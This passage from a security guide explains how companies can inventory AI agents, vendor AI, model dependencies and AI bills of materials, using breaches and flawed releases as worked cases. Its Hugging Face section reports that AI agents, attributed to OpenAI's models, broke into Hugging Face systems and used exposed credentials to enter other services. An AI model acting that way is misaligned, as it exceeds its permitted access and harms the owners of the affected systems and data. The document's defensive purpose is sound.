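| February | over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | Constantinescu |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys | longform.social |
| 7 April | 85,478 | Censys | Pogorelec |
| July | over 54,000 | Censys | Sabin |

longform.social regards the February and March figures as equally sound measurements of different things. That may be too generous to the higher one. Constantinescu describes it as a sharp jump from counts reported earlier the same day, and a total that moves so fast probably reflects the progress of the scan more than new installations.

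Censys's January count has the opposite weakness, because it searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" and would have missed any panel that already carried the new name. The 36% rise in the first week of April could reflect real growth or a narrower search on 31 March. By July the count had fallen by over a third. Some owners may have shut their agents down or moved them behind a private connection, and Censys may have removed false matches, as it seems to have done elsewhere in its AI data.

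Censys found in January that visitors still needed a token to view or use most of the exposed panels. At least 30% of the panels appeared to be on Alibaba's cloud. None of the counts shows how many belonged to companies.

For a company, the copies that these scans miss matter more. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so an outside scanner can't find a copy that an employee set up by following the normal instructions.

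In March 2026 Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw, an AI agent, at government agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks. Their concerns included data leaks and unauthorised deletion. Meanwhile, several local governments announced support for businesses building on OpenClaw.

### Finding OpenClaw on the company's own machines

Okta, which sells sign-in software, published a set of checks for Macs that can run whenever an employee signs in. The checks look for OpenClaw among startup services, files, running processes, installed packages and applications, and containers. They also look for programs listening on ports 18789, 18791 and 9090. A single match can be misleading because, for example, port 9090 is also the default for the monitoring program Prometheus. Okta therefore adds up the matches and flags a machine only if the score is above two.

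The published query doesn't quite implement that rule. It counts startup services but leaves them out of the final sum. It also adds up individual matches instead of kinds of evidence, so three processes with "openclaw" in their commands are enough to flag a machine. A dormant copy that leaves one settings file and one installed package scores only two, so the query misses it. Counting each kind of evidence once, and treating the settings file alone as reason to investigate, would fix most of these problems.

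The checks also search only for the current name. Microsoft's process searches include the earlier names "moltbot" and "clawdbot", which a company needs if its staff were early users. Another Microsoft search looks for agents that have opened a listening port, which could turn a private assistant into an exposed service. The team will have to correct that search before using it, because the published version sorts its results by a column it has already discarded.

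Astrix, a security company, offers a free scanner that searches the records an organisation already keeps in CrowdStrike's or Microsoft's monitoring software. Astrix says it receives none of the results. The scanner needs a key to those records and comes from PyPI, the package index where attackers planted the malicious copies of LiteLLM. A team that uses the scanner should pin a version it has checked, give the scanner a read-only key and delete the key afterwards.

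In a large company these searches may return more than anyone can review. Red Canary, a threat-detection firm, recommends listing the skills installed across all machines and starting with the rarest, since malicious ones often appear on a single machine. This order is sensible, but it would put a harmful skill that became popular at the bottom of the list.

CrowdStrike's removal tool stops the agent, uninstalls its packages and deletes its configuration folders, but deleting a token from a laptop does not cancel it at the service that issued it. The team should therefore first list the accounts the agent could use, then revoke its access to each one. Microsoft notes that copying only the agent's workspace folder preserves its working state without its credentials, so investigators can examine that state without creating another store of keys.

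### How many employees use unapproved tools

Three survey reports from the summer of 2026 suggest that unapproved use is common. *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) reported that two-thirds of workers used unapproved tools and that workers were sharing sensitive business and customer information with public AI tools. Three days later, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that 66% of office workers admitted secretly using banned tools. That figure appears to come from PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT incidents. In July, *More than half of employees are using unapproved AI tools at work* (Hale, 2026) reported a share that may be lower.

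The figures are less consistent than they look. The share of workers using banned tools is about as large as the share using unapproved tools, but in any one workforce it should be smaller, because every banned tool is unapproved and many unapproved tools have never been reviewed. The surveys must have questioned different kinds of workers or asked different questions, and "more than half" is about the most they support together. They also count people rather than tools, so a thousand employees who use the same chatbot add only one service to an inventory, though they may send it a great deal of data.

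A company can measure its own rate without asking anyone to confess. Each employee privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin. But about half of all employees will say "yes" because of the coin, so if 65% say "yes", the true rate is about 2 × 65% − 100% = 30%. The coin flips make this estimate less precise. With 400 answers, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. The result doesn't name any tools, so it can supplement the voluntary declarations but not replace them.

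### Banning tools or offering approved ones

Hale (2026), in *Shadow AI is actually the symptom*, blames unapproved use on failed workplace policies, tools and training. If that is right, employees whose chatbot is blocked still have the same work to do and can use a chatbot on a personal phone instead. If they do, the company has no DNS record or OAuth grant to find, and it loses the chance to move them to accounts whose settings it controls.

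This argument is weaker for agents. Much of OpenClaw's usefulness comes from the access that makes it dangerous, and an approved chatbot can't replace a program that can read someone's mail and act on it. Microsoft concludes that not deploying it may be the right decision for most organisations. For those that do need it, Microsoft recommends running it on a separate virtual machine or computer, with accounts created only for the agent and access only to data that isn't sensitive. Such advice can date quickly. In February 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus, and by May the company was testing its own OpenClaw-based desktop.

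Bans are also hard to enforce technically. Jamf, which makes management software for Apple devices, warns that its prevention list stops OpenClaw's companion app on a Mac but not the gateway, which runs the agent. The list relies on digital signature details that the gateway lacks. A company that blocked the app could wrongly conclude that the agent had gone.

The claim that bans lead staff to hide their AI use still rests largely on opinion. Udinmwen's 66% is evidence that many people ignore bans, but it can't show that the bans caused the secrecy. Testing that would require comparing these workers with similar workers whose employers allow the same tools, or with themselves before the ban. Udinmwen also describes confusion about company policies, so some of this use may continue because the rules are unclear.

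It seems better to treat chatbots and agents differently. A company can offer an approved chatbot that is about as good as the public ones and block only the few it has a specific reason to distrust. It can forbid installing agents on ordinary laptops and offer an isolated machine to anyone with a good reason to run one. Okta describes a less drastic form of enforcement, in which a laptop running OpenClaw loses access only to particular sensitive applications and its owner gets instructions for restoring access.

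A company cannot tell from its proxy logs whether blocking a tool has worked, because traffic to the blocked site will fall whether staff have stopped using it or have switched to their phones. It can distinguish these cases by surveying staff anonymously before and after the block, with a question about personal devices.

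## Finding the AI that comes with vendors and their suppliers

A customer usually cannot scan a vendor's servers, so it has to work out which vendors use AI from documents, settings in the products it has bought, and vendors' answers to its questions. This is slower than scanning, but it can show what a scan can't, such as which company runs the model and how long that company keeps the data.

Few companies seem to check thoroughly for AI in their supply chains. Panorays, which sells software for managing supplier risk, reports that 22% have a real policy for evaluating AI vendors and 13% track their suppliers' suppliers. Dataconomy describes a Panorays survey of 200 US security chiefs, 15% of whom claimed full visibility of third-party risks. Low figures help Panorays sell its software, but even 15% may be too high, because security chiefs can't easily know which risks they have missed.

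### Records that reveal a vendor's AI

Purchase records are the best starting list, since the finance department knows almost every supplier it pays, but these records rarely show AI that a vendor added after the sale. Checking several hundred vendors by hand takes weeks, so the team should start with those that hold sensitive data or can reach company mail, files or customer records.

The next source is the vendors' lists of subprocessors, the firms to which a vendor passes its customers' personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a vendor needs its customer's authorisation before using a subprocessor. If the authorisation is general, the vendor must announce changes so that the customer can object. Many vendors therefore publish the list and let customers subscribe to updates.

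A new entry for OpenAI or Anthropic in a vendor's list of suppliers is good evidence that the vendor has added AI, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. Anthropic's models are also available through Amazon's and Google's clouds, so a vendor that uses them there may list only a cloud company that has been on the list for years. A vendor that runs a model on its own machines may add no entry.

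Release notes describe new features, and the product's administrator settings show whether a feature is on for the organisation and which staff can use it. OAuth grants show what access each vendor has to other systems.

The records are most useful in combination. Suppose a help-desk vendor announces automatic ticket summaries in its release notes and adds a model provider to its subprocessor list a month later, and the settings page shows that summaries are on for everyone. The customer can reasonably conclude that the text of its support tickets now goes to that provider. It still has to ask how much of each ticket the provider receives and what happens to that text afterwards.

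### What to ask, and how to make the answers binding

In *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, Sheh and Geappen offer a taxonomy of the data sources, pre-trained models, agents and services that contribute to an AI system's output. It is meant to help customers ask the right questions. Six questions are probably enough for a first inventory.

| Question for the vendor | Use of the answer | Contract term |
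|---|---|---|
| Whose model does the feature use, and where does it run? | finding vendors that depend on the same provider | notice before a change of provider, with a right to object or leave |
| Which data does the feature send to the model? | deciding who may use the feature | a list of permitted data, and no training on it without consent |
| How long do you and the model provider keep prompts and answers? | estimating what a break-in could expose | a maximum period that also binds the provider |
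| Which of our systems can you reach, and with what permissions? | knowing what a stolen token would open | a schedule of permitted access that changes only with written approval |
| When and how will you tell us about an incident? | planning the response | a deadline in hours and a named contact |
| How do we switch the feature off? | acting quickly after bad news | a right to disable it and keep the rest of the product, with data deleted and tokens revoked |

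A vendor's answer on a questionnaire describes its practices on the day it answers. The answer becomes binding if the contract includes it, requires the vendor to keep it true or announce a change, and gives the customer a remedy, such as ending the contract with a refund. The vendor must also impose the same duties on its own suppliers. Otherwise, it can promise to delete prompts after 30 days while the model provider keeps them longer.

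The GDPR requires a vendor to report a personal data breach to its customer "without undue delay", but sets no deadline in hours. A contract can set one, and can count it from when the vendor suspects a breach instead of when it has finished investigating. The deadline should also apply to reporting stolen tokens and keys, even if the vendor has not yet established that anyone used them to take personal data.

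Smaller customers may not get these terms. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, notes that end users may lack the contractual leverage and technical visibility to check suppliers further up the chain. These customers can still leave the AI feature off, give the vendor less access or choose another product, none of which requires the vendor's agreement.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

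Drift is a chatbot for company websites, made by the sales-software company Salesloft. It held OAuth tokens for its customers' other systems so that it could pass conversations to their sales and support staff. Those systems often included Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support tickets. In August 2025 an attacker stole the tokens from Salesloft and used them to enter the customers' Salesforce accounts.

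*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker exported records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched them for passwords and cloud keys that would give access to other systems. Access with a valid token from an approved application looked like normal use, so Salesforce itself had no flaw to patch.

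Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) reports up to 700 victims for a year-long campaign that also included thefts through two other vendors, Gainsight and Klue. One theft can't have more victims than the whole campaign, so the two figures must count different things. Google's "potentially" suggests that its figure included organisations whose tokens were at risk but whose data the attacker may never have taken.

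Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline of its own case. The attacker entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days learning how the data was arranged. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the Drift connections to Salesforce on 20 August and posted a notice on its website, but Cloudflare did not realise the notice concerned it. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the main theft.

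Cloudflare then searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had pasted into support tickets. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. It notified affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the main theft. Some of those customers may never have heard of Drift, and it would not have appeared on a list of their own vendors.

An inventory of grants would not have stopped the theft, because the data was taken before Salesloft announced anything, but it could have helped Cloudflare respond up to three days sooner. Someone who read the notice on 20 August could have looked up Drift, seen that it could read support cases, and begun searching them for secrets. A company with an inventory could also have acted on every Drift connection at once. Salesloft at first indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. On 28 August, Larsen and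 colleagues reported that the attacker had also used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

The inventory would have helped more if the team had used it beforehand to reduce access. A website chatbot has to create support cases but probably doesn't need to read every old one. Cloudflare also recommends limiting the internet addresses from which a vendor can connect. The attacker used addresses at Amazon and the hosting company DigitalOcean, so allowing only a short list of the vendor's own servers might have blocked both. A rule that allowed all of Amazon's cloud would have let the attacker connect from the Amazon address.

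### Context and Klue in 2026

A smaller AI vendor, Context, had a similar theft in 2026. Its AI Office Suite let people use agents to build documents and act in their other applications. Context found an intruder in its Amazon cloud account in March, called in investigators and told one customer. According to its *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), the company concluded only on 19 April, after hearing from the web-hosting company Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens as well.

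Vercel had never bought anything from Context, but at least one employee had signed up for its tool with a work account and chosen "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings apparently permitted. The attacker took over that employee's Google Workspace account, then their Vercel account, and then reached customers' environment variables, the settings in which applications often keep keys and passwords. Vercel (2026) said the stolen values were ones that customers had not marked as sensitive, and warned that the wider theft might affect hundreds of the tool's users across many organisations.

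Purchase records and contracts would not have helped Vercel, which had no contract to enforce. The grant would have appeared in its Google administrator console, and limiting which outside applications staff can connect might have prevented it. Vercel published the application's identifier so that other companies could search their own consoles for it. Context closed its servers in March, but that alone would not have cancelled tokens the thief had already copied.

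Klue resembles Drift more closely. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, describes Klue's product as an AI platform that helps sales staff compare their company with competitors, and says Klue has 500 customers. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that on 11 June an attacker used a stolen developer token to add code to the service that connects Klue to other products. The code collected customers' OAuth tokens. Salesforce warned Klue the next day, and Klue began shutting off access that morning.

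| | Drift | Context | Klue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest reported activity | 8 August 2025 | March 2026 or earlier | 11 June 2026 |
| Vendor acted | 20 August | March | 12–13 June |
| Customers or users warned | by 23 August | from 19 April | 13 June |
| Reported scale | over 700 organisations potentially affected | potentially hundreds of users | more than a dozen organisations confirmed |

Klue's customers got a warning within about two days, far sooner than Drift's, but the attacker had already copied their data. Datadog Security Labs dates Klue's general alert to 13 June and the first extortion emails to 16 June. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) dates Klue's first public post to 19 June, after other security companies had published reports. A company that relied on the news could have received a ransom demand before it learned of the breach.

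An AI questionnaire that asked only about models would not have revealed any of these risks either, because in all three cases the attacker wanted the tokens and had no need to attack a model. Datadog Security Labs, citing the security firm Huntress, itself a victim, reports that Klue had created the original credential for a prototype and never removed it. Klue could have answered a questionnaire honestly and still left that credential out.

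The *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, lists nine products for which Klue's customers had granted tokens, including SharePoint, Google Drive and Slack. FINRA advised its members to find out whether they or any of their critical vendors used Klue. It is hard for a company to tell from its own records whether its vendors did, and the vendors may not disclose it, since a sales tool doesn't have to appear on a list of subprocessors for their products.

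Companies also can't assume that someone will tell them about a breach at a supplier. Smart Industry's *Black Kite* reports an estimate from the ratings firm Black Kite that supplier breaches affected about 26,000 companies that were never publicly named.

### Could a company trace its use of Hugging Face?

Hugging Face is a platform for publishing and downloading AI models and datasets, and many companies' software fetches models from it automatically. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

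The first disclosure, quoted in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said Hugging Face was still checking whether the break-in had affected customers' data. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) later reported that the agents took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. They reached five customer datasets, apparently related to benchmarks, and some source-code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had shipped, but Dubach points out that this does not prove the agents could not have made one.

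Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity. A good test of an inventory is whether the company could use it, on the day of such a notice, to list every system that downloads from Hugging Face and every token those systems use.

The team can find the tokens by searching code, configuration files and stored secrets for the prefix "hf_" and the variable name HF_TOKEN. Hugging Face tokens belong to individual user accounts, so a production server may depend on one that an engineer created and nobody else knows about. For each token, the list should include the account, the permissions and the systems that would stop working if someone revoked it. Tokens with write access are the most urgent, because a thief could use one to replace a model that the company's servers then load.

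Searching for tokens won't find every system, because anyone can download most public models without one. DNS and proxy logs show which machines contact huggingface.co. Searching for Hugging Face's Python packages, and for the folder where they store downloaded models, finds some machines that no longer contact the site. A container built with the model already inside may leave no recent traffic. The team should also ask its important vendors whether they load models from Hugging Face into the products they sell.

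The company should also check for its own leaked keys, because attackers can use a forgotten key to involve it in an attack on somebody else. According to The News International's *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (2026), the agents used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services, and relayed the attack through one account.

### Black Kite's ratings of 18,160 AI companies

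Ratings firms try to judge a supplier's security without its cooperation. They scan its internet-facing systems much as a company would scan its own, match the software versions to known flaws, and add other data, such as stolen employee passwords. They then turn the findings into a score. Customers use the scores to choose and monitor suppliers, and some insurers use them to decide whom to cover.

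Black Kite (2026) released a study of AI suppliers on 10 November. *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the study scanned 18,160 companies and matched 34.2% of them, about 6,200, to at least one critical unpatched flaw. The study also found weak protection against forged email at 61.7% of the companies and stolen employee logins at 6.8%. Black Kite sells ratings of this kind, and its report recommends the kind of continuous monitoring it offers.

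The 34.2% comes from comparing version numbers, and Black Kite did not test whether an attacker could use the flaws. A supplier can apply a security fix without changing the version number, so an outsider can't always tell that the flaw has been fixed. Black Kite's research chief, Ferhat Dikbiyik, calls each match "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole".

Black Kite checked one flaw more closely. Rapid Reset lets an attacker knock a website offline, but only if the site uses HTTP/2, a newer version of the protocol that carries web pages. Judging by version numbers, 2,902 companies appeared to have the flaw. Black Kite then tested for it directly. It confirmed the flaw at 963 companies and found HTTP/2 switched off at 1,059, but could not test the other 880 because they sat behind content delivery networks that relay their traffic. The version match was right for 48% of the companies Black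 Kite could test. Including the untested companies, the true share is between 33% and 64%.

The check shows that version matching can be badly wrong, but not how far off the 34.2% is, so it would be wrong to halve that figure. Unlike many other flaws, Rapid Reset depends on an optional feature. A company with several matches also still counts if only one of them is real. If each match had a 48% chance of being right, independently of the others, a company with three would have about an 86% chance of having at least one real flaw.

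Black Kite also found flaws from the KEV catalogue at 1,771 companies, or 9.8%, but the number falls to 1,001, or 5.5%, without Rapid Reset. The lower figure is more useful to a customer worried about stolen data, since Rapid Reset does not expose data.

Company size distorts the findings on stolen logins. Black Kite found stolen logins at 1.7% of companies with ten or fewer employees and at 47.3% of those with 251 to 1,000. Suppose the typical small company has five employees and the typical larger one has 500. If every employee had the same chance of having a login stolen, the 1.7% would imply a chance of about 0.34% each, and about 82% of the larger companies would have at least one theft. The actual figure is 47.3%, so on these assumptions the larger companies do better per employee, although a rating based on the raw finding would make them look far worse. Black Kite has not analysed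 the data per employee.

Outside ratings can also be too favourable. Nearly half of the suppliers with a known headcount have ten employees or fewer. A company that small may have little more than a website visible on the internet while holding tokens for hundreds of customers' accounts. An external scan would not have found the forgotten credential at Klue.

### Questionnaires, ratings and audits

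An independent audit can show more of a vendor's internal systems. For a SOC 2 Type II report, common in the software industry, an accountant tests whether a vendor's security controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The report normally lists the outside firms the service depends on, so it can also help identify AI providers. But the vendor chooses which systems the audit covers, so a new AI feature may be left out, and the auditor often excludes the controls of those outside firms.

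SecurityScorecard, another ratings firm, reports that 67% of organisations still rely on static audits and that 78% have security programmes covering less than half of their vendors. It describes the audits as out of date and sells continuous monitoring as the remedy. A yearly audit can't keep up with a product that changes every month. But for vendor AI, continuous scanning from outside doesn't show which model provider receives the data or how long that provider keeps it.

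For most companies, it makes sense to decide how closely to check a vendor by what that vendor can reach. Ratings are cheap enough to cover every vendor, and a bad rating is a reason to ask the vendor about the finding behind it. Hinton reports that Black Kite found a known exploited flaw in n8n at 93 AI companies. A customer of one of them could ask which version it runs, when it installed the fix and whether it replaced the keys stored in n8n. The six questions should go to every vendor that runs AI on company data or holds an access grant. Audit reports take the longest to read, so the team can read them only for the few vendors whose failure would do serious harm, starting with the scope of each report.

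The customer can check some of a vendor's answers itself. If the vendor claims to read only calendars, the OAuth record shows whether it also has access to mail. If the vendor says an AI feature is off, an employee can open the product and look. If any of these answers is false, the customer has good reason to ask for evidence for the ones it can't easily check.

### When many vendors use the same model provider

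A company may buy AI from dozens of vendors that all pass their requests to the same two or three model providers. Products that share a provider can fail together, so one may be useless as a backup for another. Suppose four products each fail on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, all four will fail together on about one day in 100 million, but if every failure comes from the same provider, they will all fail together on one day in a hundred.

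If each vendor's entry in the inventory includes the model provider and the cloud through which the vendor reaches it, the team can sort by provider and see which work would stop in an outage. The same list helps after a data breach at the provider, when the company needs to know which vendors sent data to that provider and what they sent.

Some vendors can switch to a second model provider when the first fails. This keeps the product working but may send the customer's data to a company the customer has never checked, so the question about model providers should cover backups too. Two providers may also depend on the same cloud. If a vendor won't name its provider, the team should record the answer as unknown, because counting that vendor as independent would make the organisation look safer than it is.

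Most customers can't avoid the large model providers, and switching vendors often leaves that dependence unchanged. But customers can plan how to do their most important work without AI for a day or two. A support team, for example, might keep its old ticket queue usable and make sure staff still know how to sort it by hand.

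## Recording each AI asset and the components inside it

Searches of the network, company records and vendor documents produce several overlapping lists. The security team merges them into one inventory, with one record for each AI asset. A good record lets the team answer questions that come up in an incident, such as who can switch the system off and which keys it holds.

### A complete record for one workflow builder

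In this invented example, a company's support team runs n8n on a cloud server. A workflow reads refund requests from a shared mailbox, uses a model to summarise each one, looks up the order and issues small refunds.

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | support systems manager, with a named deputy | finding someone who can approve an update or a shutdown |
| Purpose | handles refund requests | judging what stops if the server goes offline |
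| Location | cloud machine vm-2291, container "refunds" | finding the software to patch |
| Exposure | login page open to the internet | deciding how urgent a flaw is |
| Product and version | n8n 2.4.1, official container image | matching against new CVEs |
| Model and source | OpenAI model, reached through the company's AI gateway | tracing an incident at the model provider |
| Data reached | support mailbox, customers' names and orders | estimating what a thief could take |
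| Credentials held | mailbox OAuth token, gateway key, payment account svc-refunds | knowing what to revoke |
| Actions allowed | workflow: refunds up to £50; payment account: refunds of any size | estimating the worst an attacker could do |
| Vendors | n8n, OpenAI, the cloud provider | matching breach notices |
| Last seen | external scan, 2 December 2026; cloud console, 4 December 2026 | telling live systems from old entries |

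The record lists two refund limits because only the workflow enforces the £50 limit. An attacker who breaks into the server can copy the payment account's key and use it without going through the workflow. The record should list where each credential is stored, but not its value.

A scanner can fill in the version, the exposure and the date last seen, but people usually have to supply the purpose and the owner. Each source needs its own "last seen" date. If the external scan stops finding a server that the cloud console still lists, someone has probably closed a firewall port, and the server still needs updates.

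The AI record works better if it holds identifiers that point to the company's other records, because a separate spreadsheet of AI tools would soon contradict them. The device inventory already lists vm-2291 with its operating system and updates, the identity directory lists svc-refunds with its permissions, and the vendor register has OpenAI's contract and security contact. When the support systems manager leaves and IT closes their account, a nightly query can use these identifiers to find every AI asset whose owner no longer has an active account. If someone deletes vm-2291, the AI record should stay open until the owner has revoked the token and keys, because these can still work after the machine is gone.

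Shared identifiers also prevent double counting. For example, Microsoft says that an agent built on its Foundry platform and published to Microsoft 365 users appears in both its security and operations inventories.

### Listing the components inside a product

The record lists n8n 2.4.1, but that product contains packages by many other authors, and a flaw in one of them can expose the whole server. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists these components in a form that programs can search. Under CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published in July 2026 with 17 partner agencies, an SBOM should include each component's name, version, producer, identifiers, licence and hash. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if the file does.

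The agencies want the list to include the packages that each package depends on in turn. Customers should be able to conclude that a new flaw in an unlisted component does not affect them. This works only if whoever writes the list states which details they don't know and which they are withholding. Doing the same would improve an asset record, where a blank field could otherwise mean either "none" or "nobody checked".

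An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and AI services to a software bill of materials (SBOM). The two common SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both record them. *Minimum Elements*, a draft mapping for a tool that scores SBOMs, shows that CycloneDX records a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model". An attached model card describes such things as how the model's developers trained it. A training dataset is a component of type "data". SPDX has had separate profiles for AI and datasets since version 3.0. These profiles can link a model to its training data, and record whether a dataset contains personal information and how far a system can act without a person.

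Software can generate much of the list from source code or from a finished container. A tool that works from source code reads the files in which developers declare the packages they need. If a file specifies "LiteLLM, version 1.80 or later", the tool can't determine which version was installed on a particular machine. A tool that works from a container reads each installed package's metadata, which gives exact versions. It can also recognise model files and calculate their hashes, but it will miss a model that the program downloads when it starts. Neither method can usually identify the data used to train a model, so the publisher has to provide that information. CISA and its partners ask authors to state the stage at which they generated the list, because the results can differ.

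A hosted model is harder to identify exactly, because the customer has no file to hash and the provider may change the model behind a name without notice. The customer can at best record the dated version name, if the provider offers one. Prompts are easy to leave out of the inventory, but changing an agent's standing instructions can change its behaviour as much as new code would. A team can keep prompts with the source code and record a hash of each version.

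Tools that an agent calls at run time are the largest gap. An agent typically fetches the list of available tools from an MCP server when it connects, so the server's operator can add a tool that deletes records without any change to the agent's software. The agent's bill of materials will show the package that makes the connection, but not the new tool. The team needs dated copies of the tool list to notice the change.

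### The official minimum contents

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the first G7 guidance on what an AI bill of materials should contain. The guidance lists 50 elements in seven groups, which supplement those in an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM).

| Group | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself | 10 | author, date, tool used, digital signature |
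| The whole system | 9 | components, producer, data flow, outside services |
| Models | 13 | version, producer, hash, training methods, known limitations |
| Datasets | 10 | origin, contents, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | software needed to run the system, link to a hardware list |
| Security | 4 | controls, certifications, link to known flaws |
| Performance | 2 | security test results, uptime |

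The group discussed adding a system's level of autonomy but decided against a separate element, noting that different countries may deal with autonomy in other ways. That omission matters for agents, because knowing their level of autonomy would help to estimate the harm from a break-in. The list also has no element for the system's owner within the customer's organisation or for the keys the system holds. Even a perfect bill of materials from a vendor would therefore leave several fields of the refund server's record empty.

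The G7 list is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts it with parallel duties under the EU AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already provides for SBOMs in manufacturers' technical documentation, but these need only cover top-level dependencies, the packages a product uses directly. Vendors of online services may change their software many times a day, and CISA and its partners warn that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the vendor and the customer.

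### Finding the malicious LiteLLM release

A list of a company's top-level dependencies would have missed many of the systems that installed the malicious LiteLLM packages on 24 March 2026, as would a list of its AI gateways. Dholakia and Jaffer report that the official LiteLLM container image was safe because it pins its packages to exact versions chosen in advance. But a developer with no gateway could have received the malware through another package, as happened with the Cursor plugin at the research-software company FutureSearch. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a bug exposed the malware by making it start copies of itself until the machine crashed.

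FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM. Of these, 2,054 (88%) would have accepted a malicious version. The count leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package, so the true number was higher.

Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. Dholakia and Jaffer say about 40 minutes, while FutureSearch reports 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI carried out the quarantine, so its longer period is the safer one to search. Neither download total counts victims, because one automated build can download a package many times. Version 1.82.7 also ran its malicious code only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component.

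The right query finds which laptops, build jobs and container images installed LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 on 24 March, and which credentials each of them could read. Dholakia and Jaffer published scripts that search build logs for the two versions. By default, the scripts search the current day and stop at 12:44 UTC. The first package appeared at 10:39, so by PyPI's timing the quarantine came at about 13:11, and the default search would miss the last 27 minutes before the quarantine. Dholakia and Jaffer advise checking installations up to 16:00.

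Build logs also expire, after 90 days by default on GitHub. A company that saves an SBOM for every build can still answer the query a year later. It can also reduce the risk with a lock file, which fixes the version and hash of each package. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time had no fixed version and took the newest.

Build tools need records as well. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to a compromised copy of the security scanner Trivy, which ran in LiteLLM's build system and could read the credentials for publishing releases. Trivy can also generate SBOMs, so a company that uses it for that purpose should list it.

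### Finding copied code in model servers

Package lists are much less useful when developers copy code instead of installing it. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces one unsafe pattern through several model servers. The parts of a large model server often run as separate processes and exchange messages through a library called ZeroMQ. In the affected servers, the receiving process did not check who had sent a message before unpacking it with pickle, a Python format that can run code when opened, so anyone who could reach the port could take control of the server.

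Oligo noticed the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM".

Searching the inventory for the published CVEs would find affected versions of Llama Stack, vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. It would miss SGLang, whose fixes Oligo considered incomplete, and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve, which remained unpatched when Oligo published its findings. Searching for the ZeroMQ package instead would also return unrelated programs that use it, such as Jupyter Notebook. For the same reason, Oligo's count of thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet doesn't show how many had the flaw, though some clearly belonged to model servers.

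A better query searches the code installed on every model server in the inventory, whatever the product, for recv_pyobj, the ZeroMQ function that unpacks messages with pickle. This will miss programs that call pickle in another way, so someone should also read the message-handling code on the most important servers.

CISA and its partners suggest that developers record copied code in the SBOM as if it were a modified package of their own. If SGLang's developers had done this, a search for everything derived from vLLM would have found SGLang as soon as the vLLM flaw became public. The method depends on developers declaring what they copied, because a scanner that reads only package names can't add an entry they left out. Searching source code for comments such as "adapted from" is an easy but partial substitute.

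### Finding Starlette inside other products

vLLM, LiteLLM and many MCP servers depend on Starlette, a Python library that handles web requests, either directly or through FastAPI, which is built on it. Few security teams would list Starlette as an AI asset. SecWest's *BadHost* describes how auditors examining vLLM in January 2026 found a flaw in Starlette, now CVE-2026-48710. It affects versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 1.0.1, released on 21 May.

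Every web request contains a Host header, which names the site the caller wants. Starlette combined this header with the requested path to rebuild the full web address, without checking that the header was valid. A malformed header could make the rebuilt path differ from the requested one. An application that used the rebuilt path to decide whether a page needed a login could then let someone open an administrator's page without logging in.

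The first query is for every copy of Starlette in the affected version range. OSTIF, which managed the audit, warns in *BADHOST* (2026) that checking the host machine's installed packages is not enough, because AI tools often bundle their own copy. The search has to include container images and separate Python environments.

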